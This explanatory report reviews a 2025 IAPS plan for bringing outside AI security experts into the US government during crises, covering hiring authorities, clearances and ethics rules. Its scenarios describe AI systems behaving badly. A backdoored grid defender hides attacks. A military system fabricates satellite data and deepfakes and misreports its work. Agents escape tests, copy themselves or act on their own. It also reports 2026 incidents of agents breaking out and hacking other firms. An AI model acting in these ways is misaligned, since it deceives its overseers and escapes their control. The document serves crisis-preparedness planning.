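# Building AI Surge Capacity: a plan for bringing technical experts into the US government during AI crises

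## What is the report, and which AI crises does it prepare for?

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is a policy report on how the US government could bring in outside technical experts at short notice during a national security emergency involving artificial intelligence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published it in November 2025. Joe O'Brien and Zoe Williams of IAPS wrote it with Shefali Agrawal and Nandini Shiralkar of Cambridge ERA, an AI risk research program in Cambridge, England, and with Mackenzie Arnold and Alexandra Jumper of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The IAPS website files the report under the name of Cara Labrador, a senior researcher at IAPS, but she is not one of the authors.

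Surge capacity is the ability to bring in many extra qualified people within days or weeks, for a short time. Disaster agencies already plan this way. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) signs contracts for goods and services before disasters so that it can use them immediately afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They consider it plausible that the United States will face a national security emergency centered on AI within two to five years. Most of the people able to help work outside government, and bringing them in under federal hiring and secrecy rules would take months.

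*Building AI Surge Capacity* defines "AI security talent" as people with the technical skill to identify, contain and repair AI-related threats to national security. It narrows the term to people who can help during an incident by finding out why a system is misbehaving, judging what it could do next, containing it and fixing it. These specialists would work in larger teams with biologists, network defenders and officials who know how agencies coordinate. Many would also need a security clearance, such as Secret or Top Secret, to see classified information. Generally only US citizens can get one, which rules out a large share of the AI researchers who live in the United States.

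*Building AI Surge Capacity* supports hiring more permanent staff, but gives four reasons to plan separately for temporary help. Keeping hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries would strain federal budgets and probably break federal pay caps. AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge are those working on the newest systems, mostly outside government. Temporary staffing lets the government call on different skills as threats change. And with preparation, a call-up can move faster than ordinary recruitment. Speed is the weakest reason, since it depends on officials doing the slow vetting in advance, and permanent employees would be available even sooner. The need for current knowledge is harder to dispute, because a researcher who leaves a leading AI company for a permanent government post immediately starts to fall behind.

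O'Brien and colleagues make six proposals. Agencies would take stock of the AI security skills they already have, make more use of contracts agreed in advance, speed up and adjust security clearances, and build up recruiting teams able to judge AI specialists. The government would set up a reserve corps of vetted outside experts, and Congress or the federal personnel office would open a better hiring route for people from private companies.

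Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already examined whether the US government was prepared for an AI emergency in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which the 2025 report cites in its first footnote. They worked through three scenarios. In the first, an AI system speeds up AI research and escapes human control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In the third, a publicly released model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail. For each, they asked whether the government would notice the threat, whether the warning would reach someone senior, and whether anyone could then act. Many of their ten recommendations concern noticing threats and deciding what to do about them: regular interviews with company staff, a hotline with trained operators, an AI emergency office, and drills. One of the ten concerns expertise,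 and the 2025 report takes up that recommendation, starting from the point where the government already knows there is a crisis.

### The seven scenarios

To find their scenarios, O'Brien and colleagues first asked AI security practitioners in a survey for crises that would need both the US government and specialized AI expertise. They kept a suggestion if it was plausible within two to five years, if AI experts under government coordination could substantially reduce the harm beyond what existing federal crisis response could do, and if it clearly fell under federal jurisdiction or involved national security. Several rounds of expert review followed. The authors give no probabilities, do not treat the seven scenarios as equally likely, and accept that real emergencies may not resemble any of them.

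The authors kept only crises in which extra experts would help, so the seven scenarios can illustrate the kind of help but cannot show how often an AI crisis would require it.

| Crisis | Trigger | What the experts would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense: accidental disclosure | A company's model pieces together classified facts about US spy satellites from public sources | Work out with the company what leaked and who saw it; check other models for the same problem |
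| Defense: false alarms | A military threat-monitoring system issues unreliable alerts and skips the required human check | Find the cause; make the system's reasoning visible again; check similar systems |
| Cyber: sleeper agent | A foreign state activates a hidden behavior in an AI that helps run critical infrastructure | Find the trigger; write detection tools; design manual overrides while services keep running |
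| Cyber: escaped agent | A US intelligence agent for cyber espionage breaks out of a test and copies itself across networks | Identify the copies; help cut off their computing power and money; find out why containment failed |
| Biological: stolen model | Hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and publish its weights | Judge the danger; choose countermeasures; tighten security at other companies |
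| Biological: attack | Attackers get round a commercial model's safeguards and use it to prepare a biological attack | Establish whether AI played a part and which system; strengthen safeguards |
| Chemical: rogue agent | A company's research agent pursues a toxic substance on its own, and an employee raises the alarm | Shut the agent down; trace what else it did; advise the emergency services |

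In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These incidents resemble the opening of the escaped-agent scenario, but the agents did not spread across the world as they do in the scenario.

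The theft of model weights is a difficult case for a plan that relies on responding to crises. Wasil and colleagues had argued that nobody can get the weights back once they are out, so most of the effort should go into preventing the theft. Experts who arrive afterwards can usefully estimate the damage and help protect other companies, but they cannot end that crisis.

### A suspect defender on the power grid

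O'Brien and colleagues develop two of the scenarios at length. In the fuller one, several Regional Transmission Organizations, the nonprofits that run the electricity transmission grid across large areas, have jointly deployed an AI model built to look for cyberattacks and defend against them. The model does well in testing and early use.

Then operators notice small, unexplained, and increasingly frequent fluctuations in power flows. The AI reports that all is clear, but the operators realize that it has stopped flagging a kind of probe against industrial control equipment that it used to catch regularly. A week earlier, a foreign adversary with a record of developing cyberweapons invaded a US ally. The security team searches for an intruder or malicious software and finds neither, which leaves the possibility that the AI itself contains a backdoor, a hidden behavior that lies dormant until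 a particular signal switches it on.

Now the operators have to decide whether to turn the system off. If they leave it running, it may be helping the attackers and hiding how far they have got. If they turn it off, each organization has to fall back on its own older systems. They would then lose automated detection and a shared view across regions when they most need both. A mistake could be deadly. The report cites Winter Storm Uri in 2021, when damage to the energy grid caused over 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in losses.

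Because the attack may span several states and may come from abroad, the federal government forms a task force and calls in AI security experts. They check the system logs and rule out other causes, such as an insider. They study the model's decisions for signs of manipulation and search its supply chain for points where someone could have tampered with its training or installation. After reverse-engineering the model and finding traces in the supply chain, they strongly suspect, but have not proved, that the adversary triggered the backdoor to coincide with the invasion. They also write detection signatures so others can check their own infrastructure, and test the model to find out what triggers the backdoor. These techniques may not guarantee the backdoor's complete removal, so the experts also design manual overrides and a kill switch, and work with the operators and the developer to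 plan a full replacement.

In the story, the experts ease the operators' dilemma but don't fully resolve it. With an override in place, the operators can keep the AI running without having to trust it completely. It may not be possible to build an override in days, and the report gives no timetable for the work.

In the other long scenario, the Department of Defense runs a classified system that watches for military threats. The system reports with high confidence that hostile action is imminent and raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific, and US forces change their posture. Human analysts find no evidence to support the warning. When operators ask for its reasons, the system produces forged satellite data and deepfake recordings of the adversary's leaders. It has also been sending its assessments to senior officials as though analysts had checked them. Officials would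 leave the country unprepared if they overrode a correct warning, but they might start a war without cause if they believed a false one. The experts discover that months of learning from live data have shifted the model's weights, so that it treats minor exercises as the prelude to a full-scale attack, though a real team could not count on finding such a clear cause.

### Which skills, and how often

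The authors sort AI security talent into eight categories and list the same six for both the grid and the military system. People in foundational research and safety engineering study how to understand and control AI. They would examine the grid model's internals for the backdoor, or try to recover the military system's real reasoning. Specialists in model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would provoke the bad behavior under controlled conditions and trace its source. Adversarial defense specialists would remove backdoors and harden systems under attack. Experts in data integrity and forensics would be busiest in the military case, checking whether the live data was corrupt. Engineers who handle implementation, hardware and monitoring would build the overrides or roll a system back to an earlier state. Specialists in multi-agent safety study how AI systems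 interact, for instance when one system's false alarm feeds into another's decision.

That leaves application-layer security, which protects AI products against malicious prompts and misuse, and systems safety and risk governance, which checks a developer's controls against official standards. O'Brien and colleagues call for risk governance only after the biological attack. They call for application-layer security in none of the seven scenarios, even though the biological attack starts with someone bypassing a commercial model's safeguards. Model evaluation appears in all seven and foundational research in six, so a recruiter with a small budget could use these counts to set rough priorities. But the list of eight areas is provisional, because the detailed version in the appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, for people who protect data centers and stored weights.

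### Do the scenarios show a need for outsiders?

In selecting these stories, O'Brien and colleagues measured the experts' value against existing federal crisis response. They did not compare the experts with the failing system's developers, although the case for a staffing plan depends on that comparison. The developers know how they trained the system, hold its logs and can start work the same afternoon.

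There are still good reasons to involve experts from outside the developer. In the power grid scenario, the developer's own supply chain is under suspicion. Most of the scenarios also call for checking whether other systems share the flaw, and a company's staff can't inspect a competitor's model. In the military scenario, much of the evidence is classified, so the developer's engineers couldn't see it without clearances. The intelligence agencies built the escaped spy agent themselves, so it has no commercial developer. These reasons don't establish that outsiders would understand a particular model better than its makers do, and in some of the cases the two groups would have to work together.

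The 2026 incidents offer a small real test, and OpenAI (2026) described private organizations responding to one of them, the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team had already begun containment when the two made contact. OpenAI then worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. The European Commission discussed the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

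So a leading developer did want outside help, which supports the report's case. But OpenAI arranged that help itself, without needing a federal appointment. O'Brien and colleagues accept that industry may manage smaller crises alone, and a crisis involving a hostile state or a suspect developer would test their claim better. The episode also points to a problem for any federal call-up. The report lists Redwood Research among its sources of expertise, and in a larger crisis the government and the companies would want the same few people.

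Capability-based planning is a more systematic way to get from scenarios to needs. Defense and homeland security planners use it to work out what a government must be able to do across many possible futures, instead of preparing for the most likely one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to hand-picked scenarios because the choice of scenarios can determine which capabilities planners conclude they need. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that US homeland security planners once used, 12 concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

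The researchers address this by choosing the dimensions along which scenarios vary before looking for the scenarios themselves. They take four classes of threat (cyberattack, biological attack, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power), choose three either-or questions for each, and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers, which gives up to eight per class. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for human approval. The researchers then rate each government capability, such as containing a deployed model, on whether it meets a need in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether it is indispensable. Finally, they score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects.

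By that standard, the seven scenarios are hand-picked. They vary in actors, targets, routes of attack and consequences, but O'Brien and colleagues did not decide in advance which combinations to cover. In none of the seven does anyone use AI to seize power, though Wasil and colleagues had already sketched a coup by an AI company. Mengesha's method is also partly arbitrary, since someone still has to choose the classes and the questions, but it makes those choices explicit so that critics can examine them.

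The pilot results support part of the argument for surge capacity. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities and judged that all but one would generally need preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. But under most of the decision rules they tried, the highest-ranked capabilities were forms of coordination, namely mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The order changed only when they counted capabilities that decide the outcome of a crisis. Mobilization then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems in 32%. Containment is close to what AI security experts do, so on this evidence their skills would decide a minority of crises, while nearly all crises would need someone in charge. The evidence is thin, since the research team did the ratings itself, at most twice per capability,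 and the team does not hold the ranking strongly.

Neither approach produces an estimate of how many experts the government would need. Mengesha and colleagues map the capabilities a government must have, but leave the audit of its existing capabilities to later work. O'Brien and colleagues don't estimate how many people any scenario or skill category would require. They mention "hundreds of specialists" when arguing about cost, but don't derive that figure from the crises they describe. The number matters a good deal for the design, because twenty people on call would need a list of names and some paperwork done early, while five hundred would need an institution with its own budget, staff and exercises.

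## Where are the experts, and how could the government hire them?

The federal government already employs people who could help in an AI crisis, in small teams spread over many agencies. To find them, O'Brien and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and searched public information. The main groups they found were at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's National Laboratories and the Defense Department, with others at the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. One interviewee thought the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realize. The National Security Agency may also have a good deal of expertise, but its work is secret, so outsiders can't count its staff.

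Another interviewee named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing group within NIST, as the government's leading team for assessing AI systems. It had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it still uses the older name. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists six small teams, none of which is hiring, but gives no headcount. The British counterpart has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny" and reported departures and the lack of a permanent leader. It probably still has a few dozen people at most. At that size, even small moves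 matter, such as the planned transfer of three of its senior officials to the White House, reported in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Money is part of the reason. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version of that work.

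Other agencies have had trouble keeping AI staff, or even identifying the ones they have. Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and some have since left. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had significant problems identifying its own AI workforce. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* (2026) described the same weakness. The scarcest people are those who know both AI and a second field. O'Brien and colleagues heard that the cyber agencies have plenty of network specialists but very few staff who can run a project combining cybersecurity with AI. An interviewee said that people who know both biology and AI have been steadily leaving government.

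### The outside pools

Most of the expertise is outside the government, and each group of experts there has its own advantages and difficulties. The federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) in the table, such as RAND and MITRE, are independent bodies that work mainly for the government.

| Where the experts work | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Nearly every skill, and daily work on the newest models | Very high pay, company shares, many foreign nationals |
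| Large technology companies | Security teams with a higher share of US citizens | High pay and company shares |
| AI startups | Knowledge of particular products, such as autonomous military systems | Pay that depends heavily on stock |
| Universities | Deep theory; young researchers with no shares to give up | Scattered, unused to emergencies, many foreign nationals |
| FFRDCs | Many staff with clearances, and existing ties to agencies | Too few people to meet the need alone |
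| Nonprofits | Rare specialties, public-interest motives, lower pay expectations | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Flexible schedules and niche skills | Short formal résumés that federal hiring filters reject |

An agency in a hurry would start with the FFRDCs, because they are the easiest to reach, but would soon need the companies, because they have the most experts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) also found advanced AI expertise "concentrated in a handful of companies". The complaint about federal capacity also comes from the political right. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote that the government had lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee major trends in AI.

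The map is still rough. Nobody keeps a central list of cleared AI security specialists, even inside government, and companies are reluctant to disclose who works on what. People also change jobs so often that the map changes from one quarter to the next. It can therefore show an agency where to look first, but not how many people it would find there. The closest available figure is that the leading AI companies employ "hundreds" of researchers on safety and security.

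O'Brien and colleagues also counted only US citizens, because of the citizenship rule for clearances. This leaves out many experts. In a footnote, they report that 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022 went to people who were not citizens. They also note that most people in the United States with AI doctorates were born abroad, but that figure overstates the loss because many immigrants become citizens.

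### The pay gap

Top researchers at the leading AI companies can earn seven or eight figures a year. The General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, reached a maximum of about $163,000 in 2025 before local adjustments, and $195,200 in Washington. IFP used the Washington figure as the midpoint salary for CAISI's technical staff, and judged that senior researchers would need more, under special pay rules.

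The pay gap is enormous for a permanent job but much smaller for a short call-up. Suppose an engineer who earns $1 million a year serves for 30 of the year's roughly 260 working days. Company pay for those days would be about $115,000, and federal pay, at the $163,000 annual rate, would be about $19,000. The engineer would lose nearly $100,000, or nothing if the company kept paying their salary. Whether the law allows the company to do that depends on how the engineer enters government.

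### Three existing routes

A hiring authority is an agency's legal power to appoint someone. Ordinary federal hiring is competitive, meaning the agency advertises the post, then examines and ranks the applicants. O'Brien and colleagues chose three authorities that skip most of this process and allow people to work only when needed. The rules and pay limits below are as of 2025.

| | IPA assignment | Expert/consultant appointment | Schedule A |
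|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits, after 90 days in the job | Recognized experts from any employer, or none | Almost anyone, though one category takes only university faculty |
| Time to hire | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Possibly short, but internal reviews slow it | Usually weeks or months |
| Pay | Agency and lender divide the cost as they choose | Up to about $163,000 a year, or unpaid | Standard federal salary, all from the agency |
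| Permitted work | Almost anything except supervising federal staff | Nothing that regular employees do, and no supervising | Broad, depending on the category |
| Length of service | Two years, plus up to two more | No limit for as-needed work | 30 days plus 30 for a "critical hiring need"; longer in other categories |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), an institution can lend an expert to an agency by signing an agreement with it, and the expert keeps their job at the institution. The two sides can split the cost however they like, so the lender may pay the whole salary, and a foundation may fund the lender. The paperwork is the slow part. A nonprofit that has never lent anyone needs a certificate of eligibility, and it can't apply until it has a particular person to lend. Other agencies can generally rely on the certificate once it's issued. Lawyers on both sides then have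 to agree on terms, which might take days for one institution and two weeks or more if many are negotiating at once.

An agency can do all this in advance, but it can't make the lender keep its promise, because either side may end an IPA assignment at any time. A research group that agreed to lend its best evaluator may want to keep that person when a crisis breaks out. One academic told O'Brien and colleagues that universities are sometimes reluctant to lend staff even in normal times.

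An agency can appoint experts and consultants directly, whoever their employer is, without needing an organization to lend them. Those who work only when called can remain appointed indefinitely. Experts who give up federal pay may keep receiving a company salary, which the law forbids for most federal employees. But these appointees may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or "fill in during staff shortages", and a surge of outside experts looks very much like a response to a staff shortage. The rule is also most restrictive at the agencies with the most AI knowledge, because a model evaluator sent to CAISI would be doing the same work as CAISI's own staff. Agencies have to review each appointment for compliance with this rule, and their inspectors general sometimes check. Agencies have also made little use of this power. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had only nine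 unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021.

Schedule A is a set of job categories that agencies can fill without an examination. The category for a "critical hiring need" suits an emergency best because it has few procedural steps and lets appointees work alongside regular staff on the same tasks. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks, although a guide they cite puts Schedule A hiring in general at three to six months. But appointees can serve only 60 days in any 12-month period. Training would use up some of those days, and a job such as replacing the suspect AI on the power grid could easily outlast the limit.

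Other Schedule A categories last longer. One covers scientific and technical experts whom an agency consults occasionally, with no ban on their work overlapping with that of regular staff. Another covers university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and a third supports exchange programs with industry for up to four years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, can also add new categories without going to Congress. It has little control over pay, which is largely set by statute.

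O'Brien and colleagues discuss several other authorities in an appendix. Direct-hire authority is quick by federal standards, but the agency still has to advertise the job. The Defense Production Act lets agency heads appoint civilians outside the ordinary rules in some emergencies, with salaries capped slightly above $200,000. It is unclear whether any agency has ever used this power.

A legal route for bringing in experts is also of little use if the agency has no vacancies. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a page that predates the center's name change, invites outside experts to join as employees, guest researchers or nonprofit partners. But by September 2026, none of the center's teams was hiring.

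### Three candidates

Suppose an agency wants to bring in an engineer from a leading AI company, an evaluator from a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a professor who studies how to attack and defend those models. All three are US citizens. The table shows which hiring routes are open to each and who would pay them.

| | IPA assignment | Expert/consultant appointment | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
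| Company engineer | Closed | Open; the agency pays, or the company does if the engineer gives up federal pay | Open for a critical need; the agency pays |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Open; nonprofit, agency and perhaps a foundation share the cost | Open; the agency or the nonprofit pays | Open for a critical need; the agency pays |
| Professor | Open; university and agency share the cost | Open; the agency or the university pays | Open for a critical need or as faculty; the agency pays |

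The professor has the most options. If the crisis has already begun, the faculty category is probably best, since it requires no agreement between the agency and the university and allows more than twice as many days as the critical-need category. If there are months to prepare, an IPA assignment would let the university keep paying the professor.

The IPA is the natural route for the evaluator. Regular staff at CAISI test models, so an expert appointment there might not be allowed for that work, while an IPA assignee may do it freely. The evaluator's nonprofit has to be a registered charity, and the evaluator must have worked there for at least 90 days, which could exclude a recent recruit.

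The engineer is the hardest to place and comes from the largest pool. For-profit companies can't use the IPA, and that includes public benefit corporations, which are businesses with a stated social purpose. (OpenAI, which has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, is an unclear case.) That leaves an expert appointment, which limits what the engineer may do, or a critical-need appointment, which limits how long the engineer may stay. The Schedule A category for consulting scientists might avoid both limits, if "consultation" can include hands-on repair. Under Schedule A, the engineer can't work unpaid and could draw a company salary on top of the federal one only with a special status for short-term employees.

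So existing law lets company staff serve in government, and an agency with good lawyers and some warning could appoint the engineer today. But no route is obviously the right one, and in an emergency, comparing regulations would delay the appointment.

### A new route for company staff

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to create a hiring authority specifically for AI crisis response. It would cover experts from any employer, free agencies from competitive hiring procedures and let them set pay. It would also exempt these appointments from the usual rules on dismissal, so that the government could quickly remove anyone who fails to meet their obligations. Congress often grants such powers in a sentence or two of the annual defense bill. For example, it recently let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. Congress could also cap the number of AI crisis posts or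 set an expiry date for the authority. If Congress doesn't act, OPM could add a Schedule A category, which would be quicker but would leave pay unchanged.

Their other option is to open the IPA to for-profit companies. The Defense Department already has a similar program, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress approved in the defense bill for fiscal year 2017. A version for AI could cover only people with defined AI security skills, and only where an agency couldn't get enough of them by other means. Congress could also shorten the assignments, require agencies to report each use, and keep company staff out of rulemaking and policy decisions. O'Brien and colleagues are wary of limiting these assignments to declared emergencies, because agencies tend to stretch the meaning of "emergency" and the limit would prevent them from recruiting anyone beforehand.

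The main objection is that companies would gain influence over the agencies that oversee them. Senator Chuck Grassley has launched a review of a program that places privately employed people in federal roles. O'Brien and colleagues consider the concern legitimate but weaker for crisis work, because the tasks are technical and the stays are short.

Neither reason is entirely convincing. Technical findings can determine what happens to a company's product. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier. Transformer reported that the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Even so, an engineer on loan from a competitor to the testing team would have been doing purely technical work with a rival's business at stake. The stays would be short, but O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to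 sign people up in advance and keep them on call, so a few weeks of service could be part of a relationship that lasts years.

Company ties can also count against an expert. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A new hiring law would not stop officials from favoring or rejecting experts because of their company ties.

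Of the two proposals, the new authority looks safer than the wider IPA. The IPA is attractive mainly because the lender can pay the expert, but this is also its main danger when the lender is a company. If Congress allowed higher pay, the government could afford to pay the experts itself. Hiring a hundred engineers who earn $1 million a year, at full pay for 30 working days, would cost about $11.5 million. That is slightly more than CAISI's yearly appropriation, but small next to the cost of a national emergency. It would not cover people on eight-figure packages, and engineers would still expect to return to their companies afterwards. But the present rules already let an unpaid expert work for an agency while on a company salary, without the reports to Congress that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A well-drafted law could therefore protect the public better than the present rules do.

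The hardest safeguard to design is one for conflicts of interest when engineers examine their own industry's products. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a rule against examining the products of one's employer or its rivals would exclude company engineers from much of the work the government wants them to do. The alternative is to let them do the analysis and have permanent federal staff check it and sign the conclusions. That requires enough permanent staff who understand the work, and CAISI has very few.

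## How soon could the experts start work?

An outside expert may be months away from useful work even after an agency has a legal way to appoint them. Many of the tasks in an AI crisis require a security clearance. An expert who owns shares in an AI company also needs an ethics review, and everyone needs a badge, accounts and equipment. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to complete most of these steps in advance by putting experts on "zero-hour" status. The agency hires or contracts the experts and gets them cleared, then leaves them in their ordinary jobs until it needs them.

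### Security clearances

O'Brien and colleagues say a Secret clearance usually takes several months. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which has its own access controls, requires a further review. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interviews with the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbors and colleagues take up much of that time.

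Official figures for 2026 are somewhat better. In the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the category that includes Top Secret averaged 148 days from start to finish between January and March, down from 220 the previous summer but still above the target of 75. The category that includes Secret averaged 85 days, against a target of 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which could well include AI researchers with many foreign contacts. The improvement is also recent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that initial Top Secret clearances had taken steadily longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

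Company staff who come in as contractors wait longer than the government-wide averages suggest. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) pointed out that those averages include a very large number of military recruits. The latest figures ClearanceJobs reported for the defense industry were 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, up from 227 and 156 in its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (March 2026). More than half of the latest wait came after the investigation ended, while officials decided the case.

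Most people can start work on a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one. About 80% of new workers did so, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. Between April and June 2026, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days for the category that includes Top Secret. It doesn't necessarily allow someone to see secrets, but an agency can grant an interim clearance for that after a first review of the paperwork. O'Brien and colleagues heard that interim clearances can save several months, and that the Defense Department had begun issuing them within days or weeks. They also heard that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

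An expert who already has a clearance may still have to wait weeks or months when moving to another agency, even though agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances. One interviewee said contractors sometimes have more trouble than employees. The council's figure of at most two days covers only transfers within the Defense Department. A crisis task force would draw people from several agencies, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

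Noncitizens can't get clearances, but agencies can sometimes give them limited access. As of late 2025, agencies often rejected citizens who had used illegal drugs in the previous year, including marijuana that was legal in their state. The official guidelines set no minimum drug-free period, so some agencies tolerate almost no past use while others overlook use from several years ago.

### Shares, salaries and the employer's interest

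AI companies often pay engineers partly in shares or in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares over time. An engineer who holds either while working for the government could influence a decision that changes the value of those holdings. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) says in *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* that the potential conflict begins when the employee receives the promise, even if the shares are years away. Few engineers would sell their holdings for a few weeks of federal service.

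Special Government Employee (SGE) status helps with part of the problem. An agency can grant it to someone it expects, in good faith, to serve at most 130 days in the next 365. If a crisis unexpectedly lasts longer, the person keeps the status for the rest of the 365 days. SGEs may collect a company salary for days when the government also pays them. Their companies may also give them promised shares early so that the SGEs can sell the shares to remove a conflict of interest.

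However, the main restriction, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, still applies to SGEs. This criminal law bars federal employees from participating personally and substantially in a matter that affects their finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. Giving advice and investigating both count as participating.

Suppose an engineer works for the company that built the suspect AI on the power grid. If the task force blames the model, the company could lose contracts and face lawsuits. Selling every share wouldn't remove the engineer's conflict, because the law treats the employer's interest as the employee's own. Resigning wouldn't help if the engineer had arranged to return, since the law also covers future employers.

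The official who appoints the engineer can grant a waiver, but only after finding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the engineer's work. That would be hard to conclude if the interest is in a company whose main product may have just failed. The law has an easier test, which requires only that the need for the person's services outweigh the potential conflict, but it applies only to SGEs on advisory committees. A team repairing a power grid system probably wouldn't qualify. Congress could extend the easier test to crisis work, which would be a narrower change than relaxing the ethics rules for all company staff.

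Without a waiver, the engineer who knows the model best would have to stay at the company and answer the task force's questions from there. The government could appoint someone from another company, but a rival that stood to win the lost contracts might also have a financial interest.

Some restrictions also continue after the job ends. Former employees can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on, such as a particular research program, if the government has a substantial interest in it. MIT's lawyers read this more strictly and tell staff that they can't work on the same matter at all after returning to the university. A researcher who specializes in backdoors might therefore hesitate to join the grid investigation.

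### Contracts instead of appointments

The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff, so an engineer can work for the government under contract while keeping a company job, salary and shares. Agencies still have to prevent the company from using the work to gain an unfair advantage in later contracts. The conflict of interest also remains, because a company that investigates its own model has a reason to blame something else.

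Choosing a supplier through ordinary federal contracting can take up to two years. O'Brien and colleagues consider four faster options under the rules of late 2025.

| Type of contract | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent award | Skips full competition and public notice; a rival's protest doesn't stop the work | Other contracting rules still apply and may cause delays |
| Redirected contract | Potentially very fast, since the staff are already cleared and at work | The contract must allow the change, and existing AI contracts seem to cover mostly routine IT |
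| Indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contract | Several months or more to set up, then weeks to two months for each order | Few companies have the skills, so there may be little competition |
| "Other transaction" agreement | Sometimes slower than an ordinary contract | Mainly for research and prototypes, and only at certain agencies |

The IDIQ contract is the most useful of these for planned surge capacity. An agency agrees on terms with several companies in advance and has them compete for each order. But two months, or even a few weeks, is too long to wait while a suspect AI is running the grid's defenses. To get help within days, the agency would need to have already placed a standby order. O'Brien and colleagues' version is a zero-hour contract, under which experts are on retainer but bill only for the hours they work.

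"Other transaction" agreements are exempt from most contracting rules, and the government used them widely to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. They would suit a project to build a new tool for detecting backdoors, but they are a poor way to obtain staff because the law reserves them mainly for new research or new uses of technology. The Commerce Department, which includes the government's AI testing center, has no authority to use them.

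A company that has never handled classified work must also pass a security review of its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) aims to finish 90% of these reviews within 14 days.

Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" functions, which involve using discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf. In the false-alarm scenario, a contractor could explain why the military system was misreading satellite data and recommend ignoring its warning, but a federal official would have to decide whether to lower the alert level. Contractors also may not direct federal staff. The agency must have employees who can evaluate contractors' advice and propose alternatives, so contracting doesn't remove the need for permanent AI staff.

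### Two engineers, one crisis

Once experts are cleared and hired, it normally takes a few weeks to get them building passes, computers and access to files. They also need training in how to handle secrets and who gives the orders. Before any of that, someone has to choose the right people, and O'Brien and colleagues found that federal hiring teams are often understaffed and may not know enough about AI to judge candidates. Several agencies might also pursue the same few experts. Putting one agency in charge of hiring would prevent this, but could overload its staff.

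The table shows the timeline for two company engineers from the day the power grid crisis begins, assuming the work involves Top Secret intelligence. One has had no previous contact with the government, and the other is a federal appointee on zero-hour status. The search time is a guess, and the other times come from the official averages and from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Step | No preparation | Zero-hour status | Can the agency finish it before a crisis? |
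|---|---|---|---|
| Find and assess the engineer | About a week | Done | Yes |
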